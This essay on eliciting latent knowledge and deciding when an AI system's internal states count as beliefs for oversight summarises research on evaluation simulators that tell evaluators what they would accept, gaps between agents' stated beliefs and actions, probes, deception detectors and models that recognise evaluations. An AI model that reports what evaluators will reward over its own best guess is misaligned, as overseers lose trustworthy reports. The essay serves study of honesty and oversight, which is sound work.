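Suppose engineers give the warehouse robot a speaker and train it to answer questions. They ask where a package is, look behind both screens and reward the robot if its answer is right. Later they ask about packages that nobody has time to look for, hoping the answers will match the robot's own record.

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu explained in a 2021 report why this might fail. They called the problem eliciting latent knowledge. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) restates it as the problem of designing training that produces a capable system that honestly reports its beliefs. Training might produce an agent that reports its own view, or one that predicts what its evaluators would judge true and says that. The two agents give the same answers and earn the same reward wherever the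 evaluators can check. They differ only on questions the evaluators would get wrong, where an overseer most needs help.

### The drone and the laser scanner

Friedl and colleagues give the example of a drone that navigates with a camera and a laser scanner. Both feeds also go to a person, who can interpret the camera image but not the scanner's set of points. The drone may therefore have a much better estimate of the shapes and distances of objects than she does, although she receives the same data.

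A variable is observable for an agent if the agent has direct access to it when making a decision, and latent otherwise. The scanner's points are observable for both the drone and the person, while the shapes of the objects are latent for both. In the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, "latent" means latent for whoever asks the question. A latent variable can become observable. Astronomers used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to work out where Neptune should be, but the planet remained latent for them until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846.

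Friedl and colleagues also distinguish honest answers from truthful ones, and count an answer as honest if it gives the value that the agent itself considers most probable. If *Y* is the variable and *o* is what the agent observes, the answer *y* is honest when

$$P_A(Y=y \mid o) \ge P_A(Y=\hat y \mid o)$$

for every other possible value *ŷ*, where *P*<sub>A</sub> is the probability according to the agent's own model of the world. A robot that gives A a probability of 0.42 and B a probability of 0.58 would honestly answer "B", though few people would say that it believed the package was there. Friedl and colleagues chose this reading of the question deliberately, and note that a request for the agent's probabilities would need a different definition of honesty.

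An honest answer can be false because the agent lacks information or because its model of the world is wrong. A football referee lacks information if he repeats a reliable linesman's rare mistake. He has a wrong model if he overrules a correct call because he mistakenly believes the linesman took a bribe. Friedl and colleagues proved that, in suitable environments, if an agent is capable enough and its observations settle the question, its honest answers are exactly the true ones. This result may seem to justify rewarding true answers and expecting honesty to follow.

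### Why perfect feedback is not enough

Evaluators can only reward what they judge to be true. Suppose they ask the drone in each of 100 rooms whether the way ahead is open. In five of the rooms, somebody has painted a convincing corridor on the end wall. The evaluators look at the camera image and mark "open" as correct, but the drone's scanner detects a flat surface, so the drone registers a wall. An honest drone earns 95 rewards, while one that gives the answer it predicts the evaluators will mark correct earns 100.

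Friedl and colleagues call the second drone an evaluation simulator. They proved that if evaluators make mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that earns the maximum reward is an evaluation simulator. Random mistakes don't have this effect. If the evaluators press the wrong button in five rooms that nobody could have predicted, the honest drone still earns 95, and no other drone can expect to do better.

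If training includes no painted walls, the evaluators are always right and both drones earn 100. The main theorem concerns this case. Its proof considers that a drone might have learned either to give the true answer or to give the answer the evaluators would accept. As long as the evaluators are right, the same answers serve both goals. A drone that pursues the second goal perfectly in every situation therefore earns full reward throughout training, and a method that judges drones only by their answers gives no grounds for rejecting it. If this drone meets a painted wall after training, it answers "open" because the evaluators would, although its own best guess is that there is a wall.

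The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin had the same kind of training, in which any behaviour that achieved one goal also achieved the other. Friedl and colleagues conclude that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even with perfect feedback.

The theorem assumes that the evaluators would be wrong somewhere outside training. If they could always look behind the screens, predicting their verdict would amount to telling the truth. The theorem also assumes that, for all the developers know, the training method could produce either drone. Real training algorithms favour some networks over others, and the theorem would not apply if an engineer knew that hers favoured honest ones. That would be hard to find out. An evaluation simulator has to predict its evaluators and an honest agent does not, but people's judgements may sometimes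 be easier to predict than the facts. The theorem also gives no estimate of how often training would go wrong.

Friedl and colleagues also make the simplifying assumptions that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, that each question clearly picks out one of them, and that the agent is never wrong about what it observes. The warehouse robot might not satisfy the first assumption. If it tracks "the place to go for reward" and has no separate variable for the package, it is unclear what an honest answer about the package would be. The result about predictable mistakes also assumes that an answer affects only the reward, which would be false if an overseer acted on what the robot told her.

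### Routes that remain open

Evaluators can sometimes turn a latent variable into an observable one, as Galle did when he saw Neptune through his telescope. In the warehouse, a camera behind each screen would do the same. But Friedl and colleagues doubt that people will ever be able to observe every fact they want to ask about.

Economists have found other ways to reward honesty. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidders do best to bid what the object is worth to them. But this incentive depends on the auctioneer handing over the object each time. A robot at work receives no reward for its answers, so its training has to make it stay honest after the rewards stop.

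The theorem covers only training that depends on behaviour, so engineers could also base the feedback on the agent's internal states. Friedl and colleagues suggest this as a direction for research, but a probe trained on people's labels can inherit the original problem. If the labels were right in every training room, "the way is open" and "a person would think the way is open" would fit the labels equally well, and the probe might detect either. Engineers could test the probe in rooms where they had painted the walls themselves, but, as with tests of object permanence, this would rule out only the tricks they had thought of.

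The warehouse robot may be an easier case than the drone. Before it learned to answer questions, its job did not require it to predict what anyone would think, so its network probably contained no such prediction that a probe could pick up instead of the package's location. Training it to answer questions could create one, so an engineer who wants to know what the robot represents has a reason to probe its network before that training.

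### Reports that do not guide action

Researchers can already compare reports with actions in agents built from language models. These agents had language from the start, so they can't show what would happen if someone added language to a robot that lacked it, but they do show several ways an agent's reports and actions can differ.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, ran the language model gpt-oss-20b 200 times in a 9 × 9 grid, where it had to collect a key, get through a locked door and reach a goal. At each of 3,194 decisions, the model received the whole grid as text, reasoned in writing and chose one of four directions. The researchers used probes to estimate, from the model's activations, the probability of each possible state of the game. They also estimated how much the agent valued each state from the moves it chose. The belief-action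 gap is the expected value that the agent gives up by making move *a* instead of the best move under those probabilities:

$$\max_{a'}\sum_s q(s)\,V(s,a') - \sum_s q(s)\,V(s,a)$$

Here *q*(*s*) is the estimated probability of state *s*, and *V*(*s*, *a*) is the value of the state that *a* leads to from there.

In the warehouse example, suppose a probe gives a probability of 0.9 that the package is behind screen A, and the robot assigns the package a value of 1 behind either screen. Driving to B has an expected value of 0.1, compared with 0.9 for driving to A, so the gap is 0.8. Driving to A leaves no gap, even if the package is behind B. The measure therefore distinguishes acting against a belief from acting on a false one, provided that the probabilities and values are right.

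Okcu and colleagues compared the moves the model made after reasoning with moves they forced it to make before reasoning. The first two rows of the table come from states that were not in the probes' training data.

| Measure | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Probe finds the agent's exact cell | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Probe is at most one cell off | 95.5% | 60.8% |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
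| Value lost through uncertainty about the state | 0.214 | 0.314 |

After reasoning, the model's moves were more consistent with the decoded state, even though that state had become less precise, so the improvement in its choices doesn't seem to come from a sharper estimate of where it was. The estimated values are the weakest part of the measurement. On states left out of the fitting, they predicted 29.2% of moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. Okcu and colleagues also fitted the values separately for the two conditions, so part of the fall in the gap between belief and action may reflect the fits. An apparent gap of this kind could always be a mistake about what the agent wants.

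The researchers also questioned the model directly about the same grids. In three cases it correctly answered that a direction was blocked, although it had chosen that direction and hit the wall. They examined these cases because the agent had failed, so the cases don't show how often this happens. They also asked the questions in a separate run and supplied the grid again, so the model may have worked out the answer afresh rather than reported something it had used when it moved. In a larger sample, the model's preferred move changed 682 times while it was reasoning, but its answers about the current state changed between correct and incorrect on only 14 of those occasions.

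Unlike its answers to questions about the grid, the model's written reasoning strongly influenced its moves. The researchers interrupted the reasoning and added a sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct. When the model had given its first choice a probability below 0.7, it always switched to the suggested move. At 0.95 or above, it still switched in 62.5% of cases. By contrast, adding a pattern to the model's activations to produce a particular move worked in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as for a random pattern.

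### Reports that are out of date

An agent's answers and actions can also agree with each other but not yet reflect the evidence. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) studied language-model agents in ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, using text only. In one example, an agent sees a knife on a countertop, writes that it still needs to find a knife, and continues searching.

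Wang and colleagues collected 100 cases in which an agent's reasoning ignored a new observation. They asked the model a yes-or-no question about the ignored fact at three points and measured how strongly it favoured the right answer, correcting for its preference when given no history. Before the action that led to the observation, the model barely favoured either answer. After the action but before the observation, it strongly favoured the wrong one. The observation moved it slightly towards the right answer, but not far enough. The researchers call this belief inertia.

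When the researchers added a correct description of the situation to the model's input, it answered correctly and completed more tasks. The correct answers are unsurprising because the description contained them. The extra successes are better evidence that the agent had been failing tasks because it lacked that information. The researchers chose these 100 cases because the agent had ignored something, so they can't show how common belief inertia is.

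Their remedy makes the agent write down what it expected, compare this with what it observed, and write a revised description of its surroundings. A 3-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning completed 79.1% of unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks with this procedure and 70.8% without it. The benefit does not seem to come from the extra writing. When the researchers asked a larger model, DeepSeek V3.2, to reflect repeatedly instead, it wrote more but completed fewer tasks (46.3% against 49.8%).

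### Training agents to act on what they state

Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried to make an agent's actions match its stated beliefs in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*. In one of their puzzles, a red cylinder is under one of four cups. The agent, a model that accepts images and text, lifts cups one at a time and names a cup when it is ready to answer. Before each action, it writes a line such as "Possible: cups 2, 4".

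Untrained models often named a cup as their final answer while their line still listed several. Across three models and three sets of tasks, they gave a final answer on 3% to 68% of the turns where the evidence was insufficient and the line listed more than one possibility.

Sin and colleagues trained the models in simulators that could calculate the exact probability of each answer from what the agent had seen. The reward compared the agent's action with a good action under those probabilities. With cups 2 and 4 left, lifting either one scored about 0, while naming cup 4 scored −7.42 even if the cylinder was there. The reward did not depend on the written line. After training, the agents answered against their own line on only 0.1% to 2.2% of such turns, and their accuracy rose by an average of 17.1 percentage points.

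Rewarding only the line did not work. One model's accuracy stayed at about 24.5% on new games of the kind it had trained on and fell from 34.0% to 19.7% on simulated kitchen tasks. Training on actions did not consistently make the lines more accurate. On puzzles in which the agent explored a large picture through a small window, the share of lines that listed exactly the remaining possibilities fell for all three models.

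When the trained agents got a tabletop puzzle wrong despite having enough evidence to solve it, their line had already excluded the right answer in 85% to 97% of cases. These look like honest mistakes, but agreement between a line and an action is weak evidence of honesty, because each training update made the line and the action more likely together. The line may guide the action, or both may depend on something else in the network. To test whether the line guides the action, an engineer could change "cups 2, 4" to "cup 4" before the agent acts and see whether it then names cup 4.

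Another design, *Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026), makes an agent rely on written claims by dividing the work between two language models. The first writes short claims about the environment, each with a label from "confirmed" down to "unknown". The second chooses an action based on the goal, these claims and the latest observation. It does not receive the earlier history, so it can learn about the past only through the claims.

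In text-based games, this agent succeeded in an average of 72.8% of tasks with a 3-billion-parameter model and 79.3% with a 4-billion-parameter model. Models trained to choose actions directly succeeded in 58.3% and 74.0%. The agent's stated certainties also became more accurate during a game, and their Brier score, a measure of error, fell from 0.40 to 0.28.

The second model acts on the same claims that the overseer reads. She would still have to check that both models use words as she does, because training them together could give a phrase a meaning that only they share. Singh and colleagues discourage this by rewarding claims that a third language model judges correct. But if the first model can learn to predict the third model's mistakes, it has an incentive to repeat them, just as the drone had an incentive to call a painted wall open.

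### Does language add a belief or a description?

Engineers could add language to the warehouse robot without changing how it fetches packages. They would freeze the network that drives it and train a separate module to turn the network's activations into spoken answers. The module would describe the robot's internal states much as a probe does. Alternatively, the engineers could feed the spoken answers back into the driving network and train the module and the network together.

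An engineer can test how much a robot's words affect what it does by making two changes. She can change the robot's record from A to B and see whether its answer changes, and she can change the answer and see whether the robot drives somewhere else. If the network is frozen and a separate module produces the answers, only the first change could have an effect.

A representationalist would say that the separate module does not create whatever belief guides the wheels. If the record already represented the package's location and had enough uses, the robot believed that the package was behind A before it could say so. But the module gives the record one more use, so by Stich's standards a record that had fallen just short of belief might now come closer. A spoken answer still would not show that the robot had conscious access to the record.

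Interpretationists and dispositionalists would consider the whole robot, including its new module. Like Schwitzgebel's nursing robot, it can now tell people where something is. If it says "B" and drives to B, the claim that it believes the package is behind B explains more of its behaviour than before. If it regularly says "B" but drives to A, its behaviour is less coherent than it was without language, and there may be no fact about whether it believes the package is behind A or B.

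Friedl and colleagues avoid choosing between these views. They represent an agent's beliefs as a causal model of the world and make no claim about minds or consciousness. Their theorem applies to agents that have a best guess, so it is relevant on any view in which the robot can have one.

Bermúdez holds that the robot would need language only to consider whether its belief was true. The certainty labels that Singh and colleagues use may not make this possible, even though each label is a comment on a claim. The second model may respond to "possible" and "confirmed" as a state estimator responds to 0.5 and 0.99, without considering the claim.

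A follower of Davidson would say that producing the right words is not enough either. The separate module learned from the engineers' labels to connect sounds with activations, and it neither interprets anyone nor grasps that it might be wrong. Wang and colleagues' agents seem to come closer. They write down what they expected and note that the observation contradicts it, much as Davidson did when he found no coin in his pocket. Davidson would still ask whether they understand those sentences or have only learned when to write them. Even if a speaking robot did meet his conditions, it would have its beliefs as a speaker, and those beliefs might not guide how it moves.

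## When an internal state should count as a belief for oversight

An overseer who can't rely on a robot's reports needs another way to decide which of its internal states, if any, to treat as beliefs. Researchers who study language models face a similar problem, because a model's statements may not match what guides its output. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposed four conditions for calling a language model's internal state belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

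Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model because the usual behavioural methods work badly on it. Bets can show which of two events a person thinks more likely, but a language model can't collect its winnings, and it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could. Researchers can, however, read and change every number in its network. Herrmann and Levinstein want them to look for a pattern of activation that marks a sentence as true or false and helps determine what the model writes. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

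### Four conditions for language models

To meet the accuracy condition, a probe that reads the tag must be mostly right about facts the model ought to know. If beliefs help to explain why a model does well, many of them should be true. But researchers can check this only against settled facts, which have other properties in common besides being true. "Paris is the capital of France" is also widely believed and easy to verify online, and a probe that detected either of these properties instead of truth would score just as well. Friedl and colleagues' theorem about honest reports depends on a similar coincidence. Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that other researchers had trained for accuracy alone. These probes were evidently not detecting truth, because their accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when the set included sentences containing "not".

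Coherence requires the tags to be consistent with each other. A model that marks "Paris is in France" as true should mark "Paris is not in France" as false. It should also give the same tag to "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". A researcher can test coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way contains an even number of stars, but a coherent model's probabilities for "even" and "odd" should add to 1. Coherence alone doesn't identify belief, because other properties, such as being both true and easy to verify, can pass the same tests.

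Uniformity requires the same probe to work on every subject. The reason is mainly practical, since a researcher has to train her probe on questions she can answer but wants to use it on questions she can't. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model might track truth piecemeal, with one tag for cities and another for numbers. It would then have beliefs in some sense, but no single belief-like representation. They cite weak evidence that something like this happens, since the pattern that separates true from false statements about cities can change when the statements are negative. A representation can also easily be uniform without tracking truth. For example, a network might register the length of a sentence in the same way whatever the sentence was about.

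The last condition, use, requires the tag to affect the model's output as a belief would. Suppose a model has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to someone going out in the rain. If a researcher shifts its tag for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and the model then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using the tag. But the edit might have damaged the network, and the change in output to expect also depends on the model's aims. True beliefs would help both a model that aims to inform people and one that aims to deceive them, but the two would write different things.

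### Tests and objections

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested language models against all four conditions. They found that large models were strongly sensitive to truth, and that changing activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour. Training probes on varied data produced directions that held across subjects. Coherence was only moderate, so a probe that classifies one sentence correctly may still give an inconsistent result on a related one.

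*Believe It or Not* (2025) tested whether facts implanted in language models generalised, withstood challenges and resembled the models' other beliefs internally. Training a model on invented documents that treated a fact as true worked well on all three measures. Prompts and direct edits to the network produced shallower changes, which failed under scrutiny or worked unreliably. An engineer who edits a robot's internal state should therefore run similar tests as well as checking the robot's next movement.

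Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object that a state could meet all four conditions and still be only a working assumption, which an agent treats as good enough to act on whether or not the agent believes it. They call this "acceptance", but Ward and colleagues use that word differently, for a behavioural stand-in for belief. For example, a manager who expects a delivery on Monday may plan as though it will be late, because a delay would be expensive. Working assumptions vary with what is at stake, whereas beliefs respond to evidence. Friedman and Duede doubt that current probes can distinguish the two, and want researchers to observe behaviour in many contexts, varying the stakes and the evidence.

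In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue that the internal states a language model gets from its first phase of training are not beliefs, even if they make up a world model. Truth is the standard for belief, so someone who falsely believes they are the head chef of a French restaurant has made a mistake, while someone who only imagines it has not. The first phase of training shapes a model's states to predict text, and a false state that improved the predictions would still serve that purpose. Hofweber and colleagues add that further training that rewards truthfulness could turn these states into beliefs.

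The warehouse robot's training rewarded deliveries, not accuracy. This makes little difference to its record of where a package is, because a wrong record usually makes the delivery fail. But if the training also penalised collisions heavily, a state that registered aisles as blocked twice as often as they were might earn more reward than an accurate one. To find out whether such a state is a working assumption, an engineer could make collisions matter less, say by loading the robot with pillows, while leaving its evidence about the aisle unchanged. If the state then registered fewer blockages, it was responding to the stakes.

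### The conditions without sentences

Herrmann and Levinstein wrote their conditions for systems that process sentences. The adaptation below, including a fifth condition, is an inference from their reasons, not their proposal.

For a robot, accuracy means that a probe can find the package on new trips, in different light and after longer delays, provided the robot had enough evidence to locate it. The engineer also needs a test like the sentences containing "not", which exposed probes that had found the wrong property. She could move the screen and the package hidden behind it together, as in the test for object permanence, to check that the probe isn't just reading where the robot last saw the package.

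For a robot, the counterpart of two sentences with the same meaning is two ways of finding out the same fact. A coherent state should represent the package as being behind B whether the robot saw it go there or looked behind A and found nothing. If there is exactly one package, the probabilities for the two screens should add up to 1. To test this, the engineer needs a separate probe for each screen, because a single probe that output *p* for A and 1 − *p* for B would pass whatever was in the network.

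Herrmann and Levinstein left open how a language model's beliefs should change over time. An engineer must settle this for a robot, because a record of a hidden package is useful only if it lasts and changes when it should. The engineer can use the formula for updating a belief state as a standard. For example, a state that stayed at 0.80 while the package had time to switch screens would not meet that standard.

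*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports a test of this sort on language models. The researchers gave the models sequences generated by processes with hidden states, then used linear probes to decode the probabilities of those states from the models' activations and compared the results with the correct probabilities. At the best layer for each process, the probes accounted for 83% to 99% of the variation. As a control, the researchers shuffled the correct probabilities so that they no longer matched the activations, and the probes' scores were extremely low. An engineer could run the same comparison on a robot, using its camera and sensor readings as the sequence.

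Uniformity would mean that the robot uses one encoding across objects, places and tasks. An engineer might train a probe on packages behind the two screens during deliveries, then use the same probe to read how the robot represents the location of a battery charger behind a cabinet while it polishes the floor. If she had to train a new probe each time, the robot might still have beliefs, but she could read them only in situations where she already had labelled data.

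To test use, she would alter the state and see whether the robot's actions change in a way that suits its current job. In this respect a robot is easier to study than a chatbot. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that the most convincing evidence of deceptive intent is an action that contradicts an assertion. When a chatbot contradicts itself, it isn't obvious which of its two statements reflects its belief. It is more informative when a robot signals one thing with its lamps and does another with its wheels. We can also infer an animal's beliefs by guessing at its drives, such as feeding or fleeing. A robot's training reward supports a similar guess, though the agents that ran past the coin show that the guess can be wrong.

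The fifth condition, sensitivity to error, is a weaker version of Davidson's demand that a believer be able to recognise its own errors. It requires only that the robot's later behaviour depend on whether it was wrong earlier. This is still stricter than requiring that the state can be false, which Herrmann and Levinstein think holds for any representation of truth.

Replacing an old estimate with a new one does not meet this condition. Suppose on one trip the robot goes to A because of a faulty camera reading, finds nothing and collects the package from B. On another trip, it sees the package go behind B and collects it there. The robot ends both trips with the same information about the package. If it relies on the camera equally after either trip, it has kept no useful record of the error. If it starts to check the camera against a floor sensor only after the first trip, some internal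 state has recorded the camera's error. This doesn't show that the robot thinks of itself as having had a false belief, so it would not satisfy Davidson.

### Two states in the warehouse robot

Suppose an engineer finds two patterns of activation from which a probe can read the package's screen. One is in the network's memory. The other is in an early layer and may be a trace of old camera images. She tests both against all five conditions. The results below are invented, and each percentage is based on 200 trials.

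| Condition | Test | Memory state | Trace | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The probe finds the right screen in new conditions | 94% | 91% | 50% by guessing |
| Coherence | Average gap between the decoded and correct probabilities | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.31 with shuffled trials |
| Uniformity | The same probe finds the charger | 88% | 83% | 50% by guessing |
| Use | After an edit, the robot acts as if the package were at the other screen | 89% | 6% | 5% with a random pattern |
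| Sensitivity to error | The robot makes an extra check on the trip after an edit | 71% | 9% | 8% after a trip with no edit |

The memory state does well on every test. The trace does nearly as well on the first three, but editing it has almost no effect, since 6% is only two more trips in 200 than with a random pattern. The trace's score for sensitivity to error adds little, because editing the trace rarely sends the robot to the wrong screen and so rarely gives it an error to respond to.

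An engineer who stopped after the test for uniformity might have chosen the trace to monitor the robot's honesty. Suppose the robot signals honestly, always lighting the lamp for the screen that its memory state registers. Suppose also that the inaccuracies come from the states, not the probes, and that errors in the two states are independent. The memory state would then be wrong while the trace was right on 0.06 × 0.91, or about 5.5%, of trips. In 1,000 trips, the robot would make about 55 honest mistakes that looked like lies to anyone monitoring the trace.

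### How much evidence for which purpose

An overseer who only wants to predict a failure needs much less than this. If the robot's memory state records the package at A while a ceiling camera shows it at B, she can expect the robot to go to the wrong screen. She needs a reliable probe of the state and evidence that the state guides the wheels. The state doesn't have to be accurate, because she wants to detect its errors.

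To conclude that the robot misled its assessors, the overseer needs to know what it registered at the time. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on scheming by AI systems with earlier attempts to teach apes language, says that a deceiver must privately keep an accurate representation of the facts while misleading someone else. In the warehouse, the robot's memory state would have to register B while the robot lit lamp A. If nobody could check where the package was, the overseer would depend entirely on the probe, so coherence and uniformity would matter much more. Internal evidence may also become more important for systems that use language, since OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

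She would still need to find out why the robot lit the wrong lamp. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* adapts a classification from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape and cannot stop. A dog that whines to go out and then plays in the garden may simply have learned that whining opens the door. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to think. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, that suggests a learned response. The overseer could run a similar test on the robot by no longer acting on the lamps, in a way its camera can detect. If the robot still lit the wrong one, she could record that its signals were misleading and change the rewards, without claiming that it was trying to influence her beliefs.

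Meeting all five conditions would not make the warehouse robot answerable for what it did. Someone who is answerable can give reasons and can accept or dispute a criticism, and the robot can do neither. Most people think that dogs and toddlers have beliefs, but don't hold them answerable as they would an adult. The people who decided to give a bonus for lighting lamp A can explain their decision, and they might escape criticism if everyone blamed the robot.

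The cost of a mistake also differs with the purpose. Let *p* be the probability that the robot is at fault, *C* the cost of acting against it needlessly, and *L* the loss from failing to act when it is at fault. Acting is worthwhile when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or

$$p > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

If a needless check wastes one minute and a missed failure wastes nine, the overseer should check whenever *p* is above 0.1. If needless retraining wastes 40 hours and leaving a misleading robot in service wastes 10, she should retrain it only when *p* is above 0.8.

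*Lessons from a Chimp* argues that the importance of an outcome shouldn't affect how we assess the evidence for it. This is a reply to some people who argue that scheming by AI could be so harmful that researchers should count almost any data as evidence of it. The formula is consistent with the paper's view, because higher stakes change *C* and *L* but not *p*. An overseer can take a minor precaution at *p* = 0.1 without concluding that the robot deceived anyone.

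### Too many beliefs or too few

*Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) warns that people who wrongly attribute mental states to chatbots may misplace their trust or empathy and neglect other people. A warehouse overseer is more likely to trust her robot too much than to empathise with it or neglect people because of it. If an engineer tells her that the robot believes the package is behind A, she may assume that it also knows, as a person would, that the package will break if dropped.

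Researchers can also read too much into a successful classification. In one study, language models could distinguish transcripts of evaluations from other conversations, and the researchers concluded that the models often know when someone is evaluating them. *Lessons from a Chimp* compares this inference to claiming that a network knows whether its own computer is indoors because it can sort photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes. Similarly, a probe that detects the supervisor's presence from the robot's activations doesn't show that the robot takes itself to be under observation.

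An overseer who is too reluctant to attribute beliefs makes different mistakes. She may treat every wrong lamp as a sensor fault, even when the rewards caused it. If she expects only reflexes, she may never test whether a state that guides deliveries also guides other work, and may be unprepared when it does. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* suggests treating belief as a matter of degree along several dimensions, which would let us attribute some degree of belief to simple systems without equating them with people. The five rows of the table could serve as these dimensions.

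### The case for avoiding the word

Overseers could instead name the property they tested and avoid the word "belief". Another engineer can check the claim "Editing the memory state redirected the robot on 89% of trips", whatever she thinks of Davidson or Dennett. This wording also gives readers less reason to imagine that the robot has the rest of a human mind. Friedman and Duede similarly recommend studying what a language model does across many contexts and mostly setting aside whether it has mental states. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) keeps the word in its title but also relies on behaviour, comparing what a model says mattered most in a choice with what its choices show.

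*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* considers doing without mental terms. Researchers could measure whether a model behaves differently when an evaluation is more obvious, or detect its false statements regardless of what it believes. The paper calls this a promising practical approach, but adds that the result would not strictly be a deception detector. An overseer who avoids the word "belief" can still report that a lamp was wrong and that an internal state did not match it. If she also says that the robot deceived her, she is claiming something about what the robot took to be true, even if she never uses the word "belief".

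The word also helps people predict what will happen in situations they haven't tested. If a programmer says that a chatbot "thinks" he is using a different software tool, he knows at once what to add to his prompt. An engineer who says "the robot believes the package is behind A" can predict what it will do when an aisle is blocked or its job changes, which she couldn't do from the measurement of redirected trips alone. Critics are right that such predictions may fail, but an engineer can test them.

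So overseers have good reason to use "belief" when deciding what to test, and to name the property they tested in records that others will act on. In an incident report, they might write that the robot lit lamp A while the state that guides its driving registered B. Engineers learn more from this than from "the robot lied" and can still investigate why it happened.
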